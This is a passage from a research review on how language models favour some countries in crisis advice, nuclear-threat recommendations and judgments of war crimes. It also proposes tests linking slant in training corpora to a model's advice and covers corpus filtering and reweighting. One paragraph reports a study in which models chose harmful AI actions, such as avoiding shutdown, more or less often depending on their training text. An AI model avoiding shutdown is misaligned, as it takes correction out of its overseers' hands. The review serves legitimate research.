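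In April 2025, CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark. It was about as ready to recommend force as Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama model. CSIS presents DeepSeek's results as part of a tendency among Chinese models, but Gemini and Llama are American. All eight models gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The conference version of the paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), covers the same models. No rerun on later models appears to have been published, so the finding applies to models that are now about two years old.

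### Advice on nuclear threats

The same group has tested newer models on nuclear policy and found a different ranking of countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 9,514 prompts, with each prompt asked five times. The prompts came from 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose among five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using nuclear weapons. The table shows how often, in percent, models chose either nuclear option.

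| State advised | All eight models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| India | 11.2 | 8.9 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Israel | 11.2 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 18.0 | 9.5 |
| China | 12.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| United Kingdom | 13.8 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| France | 16.8 | 14.1 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 26.6 |
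| Russia | 16.9 | 10.8 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 28.1 |
| Pakistan | 19.9 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 24.8 | 34.6 |
| North Korea | 31.1 | 13.8 | 30.2 | 39.0 | 55.0 |

Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended actually using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude never did. The differences between states were statistically significant for all eight models. The test compared states only when the rest of the prompt, including the opponent, was identical.

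Models gave their most hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France in the earlier benchmark, but here they recommended nuclear options to the United States the least. The two results may be compatible. The published country figures for escalation cover only nuclear options, so the table would not show whether the models recommended conventional force to the United States more often than to Russia. The United States also has less need to threaten a nuclear strike because it has the world's most powerful conventional forces.

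Other parts of the nuclear benchmark look more like the earlier results. When asked how strongly to act against another country's nuclear programme, the models chose the most forceful option 9.1% of the time for the United States, 7.0% for Russia and 3.7% for China. Israel, which has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, had the highest rate, at 22.1%.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that figure was 42%. The averages in the table are therefore much more reliable than any single piece of advice.

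### Judging the same act by two countries

To test models' judgments, Abboud and colleagues gave each of seven open models 800 pairs of country-swapped prompts about war crimes and other violations of international law. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored five kinds of unequal treatment, such as loaded wording or blame, from 0 to 3 each, for a total of up to 15.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, even when the countries stay the same. To measure this baseline, the researchers reworded only the opening line of some prompts and compared the new answers with the old ones. Rewording alone produced an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 for swapping countries that were in conflict or at odds with each other, so about two-thirds of the apparent unevenness arose without any change of country. All seven models still treated rival countries less evenly than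 they treated invented countries or pairs such as France and Germany.

Abboud and colleagues also worked out which country the judge's scores favoured. The table's two right-hand columns show how often it was the first country, among pairs with a clear direction. These figures come from a smaller sample that the judge scored both with the countries' names visible and with them hidden.

| Countries | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | No clear direction | First country's share, names visible | First country's share, names hidden |
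|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | 28 | 176 | 48 | 18% | 28% |
| China and the United States | 48 | 154 | 64 | 21% | 46% |
| Iran and Israel | 22 | 171 | 66 | 13% | 36% |
| North and South Korea | 23 | 192 | 50 | 16% | 35% |

The models' answers were identical in the last two columns because the country names were hidden only from the judge. The lean towards Ukraine mostly remains, but the lean towards the United States over China almost disappears. Either the judge had its own bias between the two countries, or it needed the names to detect a real difference. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these possibilities. Each figure is also based on only about 30 pairs.

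In one task, the models rated the severity of the violation from 1 to 10. The typical rating was 10 whichever country was responsible, and swapping rival countries changed the rating by an average of only 0.37 points, compared with 0.22 for the control pairs. A user who read only the rating would see hardly any bias, but the models' wording differed more.

For two of the seven models, much of the unevenness came from objections to the scenario. In 22.3% of rival pairs, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the facts, or a country's status as a state, for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, objected that Yemen's armed forces had no means of dropping a 2,000-pound bomb, but accepted the same story about Saudi Arabia. When the researchers told the models to assume the stated facts were accurate, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell by 1.08 points from 4.96.

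A user's nationality made much less difference. The researchers began some prompts with a line such as "I'm a law student from Russia", naming either the aggressor's or the victim's country. They scored each pair of answers +1 if it shifted towards the user's country, −1 if it shifted away and 0 otherwise. Average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 across the models. Qwen3.5-397B had the largest effect, with 21% of pairs moving towards the user's country and 9% moving away, and was the only model whose net shift was statistically significant. A diplomat who mentions their nationality is therefore unlikely to get an analysis from these models that consistently takes their country's side.

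### Predicting what a state will do

Researchers have studied predictions the least. The closest country-level evidence comes from the Security Council test by Choi and colleagues, in which three of the four models simulated Chinese votes that were more cooperative than China's real ones. Voting on a draft resolution is very different from deciding whether to invade, so the test is weak evidence of how models would predict an attack.

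A direct test could use past crises that ended after a model's training data did. For each crisis, the model would give the probability that a named country would use force within, say, 30 days. The bias for that country is then

bias = average predicted probability − share of crises in which it used force.

If a model gave Russia an average 60% chance of using force across 50 crises, and Russia used force in 20 of them, the model's bias would be 60% − 40% = +20 percentage points. This would mean it exaggerated the threat. A reliable estimate requires many crises for each country, and few countries have that many. Even with 50 crises, the observed share in which Russia used force has a margin of error of about 14 points.

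### Why harsh judgments can go with mild advice

These results suggest that models judge Russia more harshly than Ukraine for the same act, recommend less force to Russia than to the United States, and may expect China to be more cooperative than it is. The findings come from different models, and no published study appears to have tested one model on all three questions about the same crisis. But there are several reasons why a single model might show all three patterns.

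Advising a country to use less force doesn't necessarily favour it. A person who distrusts the Russian government would probably advise it to keep its army at home. The same person might recommend force to Britain because they expect Britain to use it for good reasons. Mild advice to Russia and harsh judgments of Russia could therefore both reflect distrust.

A model's harsh judgment of a country can also lower the rate at which it advises that country to use force, because no country is ever its own opponent. Suppose a model recommends force in 30% of disputes with the United States or Britain and in 50% of disputes with Russia, whichever country it is advising. If each of the three faces the other two equally often, the United States and Britain are advised to use force 40% of the time, and Russia only 30%. The model therefore appears to give Russia milder advice, even though its recommendations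 depend only on the opponent. The effect shrinks quickly as the number of opponents grows. With 39 opponents, it would add only half a percentage point to the American figure. It matters most in scenarios with few possible pairings, such as the one about the border treaty. Jensen and colleagues suggest examining opponents separately in future work, which would show whether models advise other states to be tougher on Russia.

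A model may also predict when asked for advice. When a prompt asks how North Korea should respond, the model may draw on what North Korea usually does or says it would do, so the 31.1% rate of nuclear options for North Korea may be partly a prediction. Researchers could check this by asking the same model what North Korea will do and, in a separate conversation, which option would serve its people best. If the two answers were always the same, the advice would probably be a prediction.

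### Slant or knowledge of how states behave

Jensen and colleagues warn that not every difference in how models treat countries is a bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that recommends more nuclear threats to Pakistan than to India may reflect the two countries' policies. In a small follow-up, the researchers reran 17 of the prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, and a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

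Models' knowledge of nuclear policy would explain the country ranking in the nuclear benchmark better than a simple preference for the West. Models chose nuclear options about as often for France as for Russia, and slightly less often for China than for Britain. But this knowledge does not explain the size of every gap. GLM-4.7 chose nuclear options 55.0% of the time for North Korea and 12.6% for the United States, while Claude's rates were 13.8% and 8.2%. Both models presumably know that North Korea has nuclear weapons and makes threats, so that knowledge alone cannot explain why their results differ so much.

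A researcher could separate knowledge from slant by describing an invented country with North Korea's arsenal, official policy and lack of allies. If the model gave this country the same advice it gives North Korea, the stated facts would be enough to explain that advice. If it recommended far fewer nuclear threats to the invented country, the difference would come from something else the model associates with North Korea's name, which might be hostile news coverage or an accurate fact that the description left out.

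The results on conventional force are harder to interpret. The United States and Britain have often used force abroad, and a model that had learned this could recommend force to them more often. Jensen and colleagues instead suggest that type of government may have an influence, since political scientists have long debated whether democracies fight differently from other states.

### Caution

Post-training often teaches models to avoid recommending violence, and this caution could be stronger for some countries than for others. Outright refusals were too rare to explain the results. In the first benchmark, the highest refusal rate for any country was just over 4%, for Claude's advice to Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, the eight models refused six times in about 380,000 responses.

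A model could be cautious in which options it chooses overall and still treat countries differently. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose nuclear options least often of the eight models, in 8.3% of its answers. Its rate was 19.6% for North Korea and 5.9% for the United States, a larger gap than Claude's. If caution explains this difference, that caution must vary by country.

### Prompt wording and settings

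Much of the concern about models in crises goes back to Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five models play a war game. In each game, a single model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Because the nations were invented, the study did not test whether the models favour some real countries over others.

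Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used one small model, Mistral 7B, to repeat a simplified version of an earlier experiment, and found that the model's behaviour depended heavily on how they set it up. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and varied the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

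| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to balance goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin, because they ran only ten games with each setting and never tried the changes on the models from the original study. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every threat would have received an excellent score. A low temperature also doesn't guarantee restraint. In the first CSIS benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B ran at a temperature of 0 and still chose force more than 40% of the time.

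A prompt's wording can change how much force a model recommends, but it does not explain why the advice differs between countries. In the nuclear benchmark, the researchers added sentences to some prompts saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. These sentences had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, raising its rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. Changing the country from the United States to North Korea raised the same model's rate by 26.5 points, even though the prompts for both countries used the same versions of the wording.

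The results also depend on which options the model is given. In the first benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended threatening force most of the time when that option was added, regardless of the country it was advising. The United States and Britain were still the most likely to be advised to threaten or use force. Counting only advice to use force would therefore miss part of the difference between countries.

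### The same crisis in another language

The language of the prompt could also change the advice. Mehmetcik (2026), in *The Shibboleth Effect*, tested this with an invented maritime dispute modelled on the one between Greece and Turkey. Six models, each in a fixed role, played ten games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o then rated how coercive each public statement was, from 0 (cooperative) to 1 (openly threatening).

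| Model | Role resembles | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Greece | 0.645 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o | Turkey | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| Mistral Large | France and the EU | 0.834 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.480 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Russia | 0.445 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | An international institution | 0.870 | 0.755 |

Llama became more threatening in Turkish, while Gemini and DeepSeek became less threatening. Mehmetcik reports that all three changes remain significant after a Holm correction, which makes the test stricter when a study runs many comparisons. With twelve comparisons, the three smallest p-values must be below about 0.0042, 0.0045 and 0.0050, respectively. The published values are 0.002, 0.005 and 0.006, so only Llama's change clearly passes.

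The design also makes it hard to attribute a change to a particular model. Llama always played the country resembling Greece, and Turkish text may portray Greece as aggressive, so another model in that role might have changed in the same way. The models also responded to one another, so if Llama issued more ultimatums in Turkish, Gemini's calmer statements could have been an attempt to settle the dispute. Rotating the models through the roles would help with the first problem, and giving every model the same fixed messages would remove the second. In addition, no human checked GPT-4o's ratings of the Turkish statements.

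Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a language shifts every model's answers in the same direction. Jensen and colleagues cite another example, a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Both CSIS benchmarks used only English, so their rankings of countries may not hold for a ministry that works in Thai or Khmer.

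### What governments are known to do

Several governments are adopting language models, but public accounts mostly describe access, experiments and plans. Jensen and colleagues cite an October 2024 US presidential memorandum on using AI in national security, a State Department effort to encourage staff to experiment with AI, and NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the US Air Force gave its personnel to try. According to Elbaum and Panter, developers were already building tools in 2025 to help senior American officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes AI models as increasingly present in militaries and foreign ministries.

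Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have publicly said in some form that humans will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Those commitments still allow a model to summarise the intelligence or draft the options that a leader sees.

None of these works identifies a threat assessment or crisis decision that changed because a model favoured a country. They also don't report which models officials consult on such questions, what instructions the models receive, or how often officials follow the advice. Jensen and colleagues point out that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested, so a foreign ministry that wanted to know whether its own system favoured certain countries would have to run the comparison on that system.

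## How to test whether corpus slant predicts crisis advice

No published study appears to have measured how a training corpus treats different countries and then checked whether those measurements predict the same model's threat ratings or crisis advice. Jensen and colleagues write that the gaps between countries in their nuclear benchmark may come from training data or post-training, but that their design can't establish the cause.

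Chupilkin comes closest to this test. He tested models in different languages on the war in Ukraine, gave each country the average score of its official languages, and compared these scores with public opinion and government actions there. More pro-Russian scores went with more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), less support for Ukraine in UN votes (0.38 across 183) and less aid to Ukraine (−0.71 across 41 donors). We would expect these correlations if the models learned the politics of each language's speakers from text in that language. But Chupilkin didn't examine any training text, and the models he tested rated statements about the war rather than advising a government.

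Li and colleagues gave models state-media articles to consult while answering questions about disputed territories, and the answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media was supplied. But they did not control the text used in training, and a model that repeats an article it is given may have learned little from similar articles in training.

### Comparing a corpus with its model's advice

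An observational test would use a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo 3. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* reports that the developer also released the code and training logs. The main pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, contains 6 trillion tokens, according to the press release on Business Wire.

The researcher would calculate a stance index for each country in each language, correcting it with human labels. The model would then advise one fixed state, perhaps an invented one, in a set of crises where only the opponent's name changes. The advised state has to stay the same because mild advice to a country can reflect distrust of it. The simplest analysis fits

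force = a + b × stance + controls + error

where "force" is how often the model recommends force against a country and "stance" is the corpus's index for that country. If friendlier text leads to milder advice, *b* is negative. The same analysis would work for threat ratings.

The main difficulty is that a country's real conduct can make corpus slant correlate with crisis advice even if the slant has no effect. If a state has invaded its neighbours, the invasions may explain both the hostile text about it and the model's advice to arm against it. A neutral list of the invasions and their dates might have produced the same advice. Since a model learns about conduct only through text, researchers have to separate the effect of what the documents report from the effect of how they slant it.

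Suppose aggressive conduct has a correlation of −0.7 with favourable text and +0.6 with advice to use force. Even if slant has no effect at all, text and advice will then have a correlation of −0.7 × 0.6 = −0.42. Controlling for conduct gives the partial correlation

[r(text, advice) − r(text, conduct) × r(advice, conduct)] / √{[1 − r(text, conduct)²] × [1 − r(advice, conduct)²]}

which is correctly 0 here. But that requires a perfect record of conduct. If the researcher's record has a correlation of only 0.8 with what states really did, the two conduct correlations shrink to −0.56 and +0.48, and the partial correlation is −0.21. Half of the false relationship survives the control.

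Jensen and colleagues based their scenarios partly on two datasets of past international crises and militarised disputes. These datasets could supply the historical record, though an imperfect one.

Comparing languages can avoid this problem, since Russia's conduct is the same whether people describe it in Russian or in English. If slant transfers from training text to advice, a model whose Russian training text is much friendlier to Russia than its English text should give milder advice about Russia when asked in Russian than when asked in English. Repeating the comparison for many countries would show whether the differences in text predict the differences in advice. OLMo 3 is a poor choice for this test because its training data is mostly English.

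Translating a prompt may not be enough to make a model reason in that language. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) prompted models in French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic to judge countries' political history. It reports that the models often still reasoned in English, so the differences it found between languages are a lower bound.

The test should also control for how much coverage each country gets. A country with only forty documents has an unreliable index, and the model may give vague advice about it because the training data contained little information on it. But coverage is one form of slant, so controlling for it could remove part of the effect under study. The researcher should therefore report the result with and without that control. Post-training is easier to account for, because the researcher can repeat the test on the base model and on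 the checkpoint from each later stage.

### How many countries are enough?

A high correlation means little if it comes from a few data points. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between Falcon 2's positions and its training data, over eight policy issues. To calculate the 95% interval, one first converts the correlation *r* to Fisher's *z*, whose sampling error is close to a normal distribution:

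z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.376

The standard error depends only on the number of units, *n*:

1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √5 ≈ 0.447

The interval for *z* is therefore 1.376 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or 0.499 to 2.252. Converting both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) gives an interval for *r* of 0.46 to 0.98. Squaring both ends means the training data might account for anywhere from 21% to 96% of the variation in the model's positions.

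The same conversion shows how many units a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the usual 5% significance level,

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.3 (Fisher *z* = 0.310) with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level requires about 85 independent units. With the 28 country pairs that Bladon and Bent used, the smallest correlation the study could detect with the same power is about 0.5 (*z* = 2.80 / √(28 − 3) = 0.56).

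Even that is too optimistic, because the 28 pairs come from only eight countries. Each country appears in seven pairs, so one error in China's stance index would affect all seven. With eight independent units, a study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.85 or stronger. With the nine nuclear-armed states in the nuclear benchmark, the minimum would be about 0.82. A researcher who wants to use pairs can get a valid p-value by shuffling the eight stance scores among the countries many times and counting how often the shuffled scores predict the advice at least as well as the real ones.

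Asking more questions makes each country's score more precise but doesn't add countries. The 85 countries also may not be independent units, since allies and neighbours often get similar coverage. Many of the 183 countries in Chupilkin's UN comparison share official languages and therefore have identical scores. When he merged countries with the same set of languages as a check, the correlation rose slightly, to 0.45.

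Measurement error further increases the number of countries needed. If 70% of the variation in the stance index and 80% of the variation in the advice scores is real, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.3 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.22. Detecting it would take about 154 countries, which is most of the countries in the world, including many that the corpus hardly mentions.

### Training models on different accounts

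An experiment can avoid the problem of conduct by changing the training text while real-world conduct stays the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, with text about AI systems rather than geopolitics. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI, and then asked the models to choose between acceptable and harmful actions by an AI, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

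The base model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. After identical post-training, the model trained with good examples still chose harmful actions least often, but the one trained with bad examples now chose them less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The effect of training text on a base model may therefore not predict even the direction of its effect on the chat model.

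A geopolitical version could use Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which broke off relations in 2017. Both have large English-language state media, with 3.58 million and 2.02 million pages in Li and colleagues' collection. One group of models would train on Qatari accounts of the dispute and the other on Emirati accounts, matched by event, date, length and number of copies. The rest of the corpus would be identical. In each crisis, the models would advise the same invented third state, with Qatar as the opponent in one version and the Emirates in the other. The measure for each model is

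lean = rate of force against the Emirates − rate of force against Qatar

and transfer is the difference between the two groups' leans. Say the models trained on Qatari accounts recommend force against the Emirates in 34% of crises and against Qatar in 22%, a lean of +12 points. The models trained on Emirati accounts have rates of 26% and 30%, a lean of −4. Transfer is then 16 points. The subtraction removes any lean that both groups learned from the rest of the corpus, including one that reflects the two states' actual conduct. If the leans after identical post-training were +5 and +1, a quarter of the effect would have survived.

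The accounts would differ in both their factual claims and their tone. To separate these, the researcher could train two more groups on the same articles rewritten as plain lists of each side's claims. If the advice differed just as much, the claims alone could explain the effect. Another version could use invented countries and incidents, and swap the names in half of the runs so that any associations with the names cancel out.

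The test crises should also differ from those in the articles. Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of harmful choices only on questions about scenarios the documents covered, while the rate on other questions stayed at 40%. Similarly, a model might repeat Qatar's account of the 2017 crisis without rating the Emirates as any less trustworthy in a new dispute over fishing rights.

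Jensen and colleagues have published all the scenarios in their nuclear benchmark. A researcher could adapt these scenarios by changing the opponent instead of the advised state. The group keeps the full set from its earlier benchmark private so that it stays out of future models' training data.

### Cost and model size

Each of Tice and colleagues' base models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random starting points. Repeats matter because two models trained on the same text can give somewhat different advice. If the leans of such models had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a transfer of 5 points with 80% power would take about seven runs per group, or fourteen runs and about 280,000 chip-hours in total.

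A design that needs less compute adds the accounts only at the end of training. Tice and colleagues also trained a finished base model on an extra billion tokens, half of them from new documents about AI. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, each such run would take about 36 chip-hours, and fourteen would take roughly 500, before post-training. However, text added late had a larger effect on their base models, so this design could exaggerate the effect the same articles would have if a developer scattered them through the corpus. It would work best as a first test, followed by a few full runs if it found an effect.

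Smaller models could provide an even cheaper check. *DataDecide* (2025) describes a set of models trained on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. A researcher could calculate stance indices for each corpus and see whether they predict the models' preferences between country names. But with 25 corpora, the test would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.53 or more, and models this small may be unable to follow a complicated crisis. Finding no effect would therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

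### Tracing advice to documents

If a model gives slanted advice, a researcher will want to know which documents were responsible. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches an OLMo model's entire training data (3.2 billion documents for the largest model tested) for word sequences in its answer. The tool finds the longest exact matches, keeps those with the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds on average because the index is sorted in advance. The search also covers the post-training data, so it could show that a phrase in the advice occurs only there.

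Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer. The tool could also miss a real influence, since a model could adopt Cambodia's account of the clash in its own words and leave no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in a test on computer code, the tool did poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens once the variables were renamed. A one-word recommendation, such as "attack", would match too many documents for the results to be useful.

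Influence functions don't rely on shared wording. They estimate how a model's answer would change if a document had been missing from its training, without actually retraining it:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Each *g* lists how the model's error on that text changes as each weight changes. The matrix *H* adjusts for how strongly the total training error responds to changes in the weights. The score is high when training on the document would change the weights in a way that makes the answer more probable. *H* is too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers use approximations.

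Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these methods. They trained one model on the full data and a second without the sentences behind particular facts, such as those that mention both Warsaw and Poland. They then checked whether the methods could find the removed sentences for facts that only the first model had learned. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. In one test on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one half. Applied to crisis advice, such a method might return thousands of pages that only mention Cambodia in passing.

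*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a simple keyword search does better than data attribution methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites findings that influence scores can correspond weakly to the effect of removing documents. Researchers can use tracing to choose which documents to investigate, but they still have to retrain the model without those documents to see whether the advice changes.

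### Which results would settle the question

The researcher should decide before training how large a difference would matter, and should check that the models have learned the accounts. Asked who caused the 2017 dispute, the two groups of base models should give different answers. If they don't, identical crisis advice would show only that the training had failed to teach the accounts. If they do, the results would mean the following:

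| Base models' advice | Advice after identical post-training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the accounts | Follows the accounts | Slant transfers and survives post-training |
| Follows the accounts | No meaningful difference | Slant transfers, but post-training removes or hides it |
| No meaningful difference | Follows the accounts | Post-training brings out an effect that the base test missed |
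| No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference | Evidence against transfer of the size tested |

A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough to conclude that there is "no meaningful difference." With seven runs per group and the variation assumed earlier, the 95% margin of error would be about ±3.5 points. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out a transfer of 5 points, but not one of 2. A positive result would be more convincing if doubling the number of one-sided articles increased the effect, and if the result held for a second pair of countries.

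## Reducing slant by changing the training text

If slanted text makes a model favour some countries, a developer can try to fix the text before training. No published trial appears to have done this and measured the model's favourability towards countries before and after. The closest is the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, which did the opposite. It added Chinese state news to the training text, which made the model more favourable to China.

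Developers' existing filtering seems to have little effect on a corpus's political direction. The four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared were filtered very differently, yet their positions on eight policy issues had an average correlation of 0.96. The strength of those positions varied more. On open foreign policy, for instance, The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least filtered of the four, differed significantly from the two OLMo 3 corpora. But general filters mostly target text quality, so this comparison can't show what a filter targeting one government's text would do. The comparison also covers only English documents.

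### Removing state-coordinated text

The simplest way to remove state-coordinated text is to delete every page from a list of domains. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how a Latvian company did this for a model that covers 34 European languages. The developers removed sites that the EU had sanctioned or that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, including the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that publishes millions of articles a year. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The developers tested the model's grammar, reading comprehension, exam knowledge and translation, but report no test of how it treats Russia or Ukraine.

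A domain list misses copies on other sites, which make up most of the copies in the Chinese case. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news domain. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, gives an English-language example. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary on the Iraq War through a commercial press-release service, and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce the release almost word for word. Lists also go out of date quickly. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

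Text matching can find copies on any site, but it requires an archive of the government's text, and it deletes some pages that a developer would want to keep. Removing every match that Waight and colleagues found would delete only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mention a particular leader or institution. The deleted documents would include any matches that quote the government to criticise it. A developer could delete just the copied passages, though this might leave a rebuttal without the claim it responds to.

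Removal would probably reduce the slant only partly. In the Llama 2 experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China, and no filter can restore articles that censors blocked. Removal could also make the model worse at crisis advice. Such advice has to take into account what the other government says, such as China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and official statements are an obvious source of that information.

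Any blocklist also reflects its compilers' judgment about which states' media to distrust. The EU's sanctions target Russian outlets, and the TildeOpen developers applied their topic filter only to Russian-language text. Such a filter would delete an exiled newspaper's report on the war along with the Kremlin's, while keeping the Ukrainian government's statements in Ukrainian. This adds a slant if the standard is equal treatment of the two countries, but it might remove one if the standard is their actual conduct and the deleted text was mostly false.

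The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank in Washington, wants AI companies to keep their own indexes of state-aligned outlets and give those outlets less prominence in answers. FDD's own experts decided which outlets to include in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), its study of the sources that chatbots cite. They counted Qatar's Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as state-aligned, but not the BBC. FDD concedes that such decisions require some judgment, and experts in Doha or Ankara might have decided differently.

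Using the same published criteria for every country reduces this problem, but the ratings can still change abruptly. In 2025, State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues' collection contains about 9 million English pages from the agency's outlets, more than from all Russian state outlets combined. A developer who removed pages from controlled outlets would have kept the agency's pages under the 2024 ratings but deleted them under the 2025 ratings, including articles from a decade earlier.

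### Reweighting sources and languages

A developer can change how often the model trains on each source instead of deleting documents. To do this, the developer has to decide what deserves equal weight. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents about a dispute between two invented countries, Arland and Borland. Arland's press wrote 700 of them, Borland's wrote 200, and 100 come from a neighbour, Corland. Every document takes a side. The stance index towards Arland is +0.8 in Arland's documents, −0.6 in Borland's and 0 in Corland's. Each country has its own language, with 10 million speakers in Arland, 60 million in Borland and 30 million in Corland.

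| Equal weight for each | Arland's share | Borland's share | Corland's share | Stance index towards Arland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 70% | 20% | 10% | +0.44 |
| Country | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | +0.07 |
| Speaker | 10% | 60% | 30% | −0.28 |

The same documents can thus favour Arland, be nearly balanced, or favour Borland. A developer who leaves the corpus unchanged is in effect choosing the first row.

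Reweighting also requires repeating scarce text. To give each country a third of a 1,000-document corpus, the developer would have to use each of Corland's documents 3.3 times. TildeOpen's developers set a limit of 2.5, because the risk that a model memorises a document increases at three or four repetitions. Under that limit, Corland could supply only 250 documents, counting repeats, so the developer would have to discard 450 of Arland's 700 to keep the shares equal.

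The TildeOpen developers could not balance their languages by repeating text alone. Repetition raised their Latvian text from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion, but they had 397.4 billion in English. They therefore also changed the order of training, so that the model saw all the languages in equal amounts for the first 7.5% of training and the last 25%, and in more natural proportions in between. In a small test, the model made fewer than one error per 100 words of Latvian, compared with almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. This is good evidence that reweighting can improve a model's command of a language, but the test did not measure slant.

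Giving a language more weight could even increase slant, because it also gives more weight to whoever writes much of the text in that language. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 7.7% of FineWeb-2's pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 7.0% of its pages in Latin-script Serbian. All of the state media pages in Nynorsk came from independent broadcasters, while 95.5% of those in Serbian came from controlled outlets. Doubling the weight of both languages would double the amount of text from both kinds of outlet.

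Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should document what a corpus contains, rather than try to balance it, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to the text. They consider true political neutrality impossible, and point out that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean making room for defences of Nazism. Documentation alone wouldn't make a model less slanted. But every developer has to weight the sources somehow, and publishing the weights would at least let a reader in Borland see which row of the table the developer had chosen.

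### Adding missing accounts

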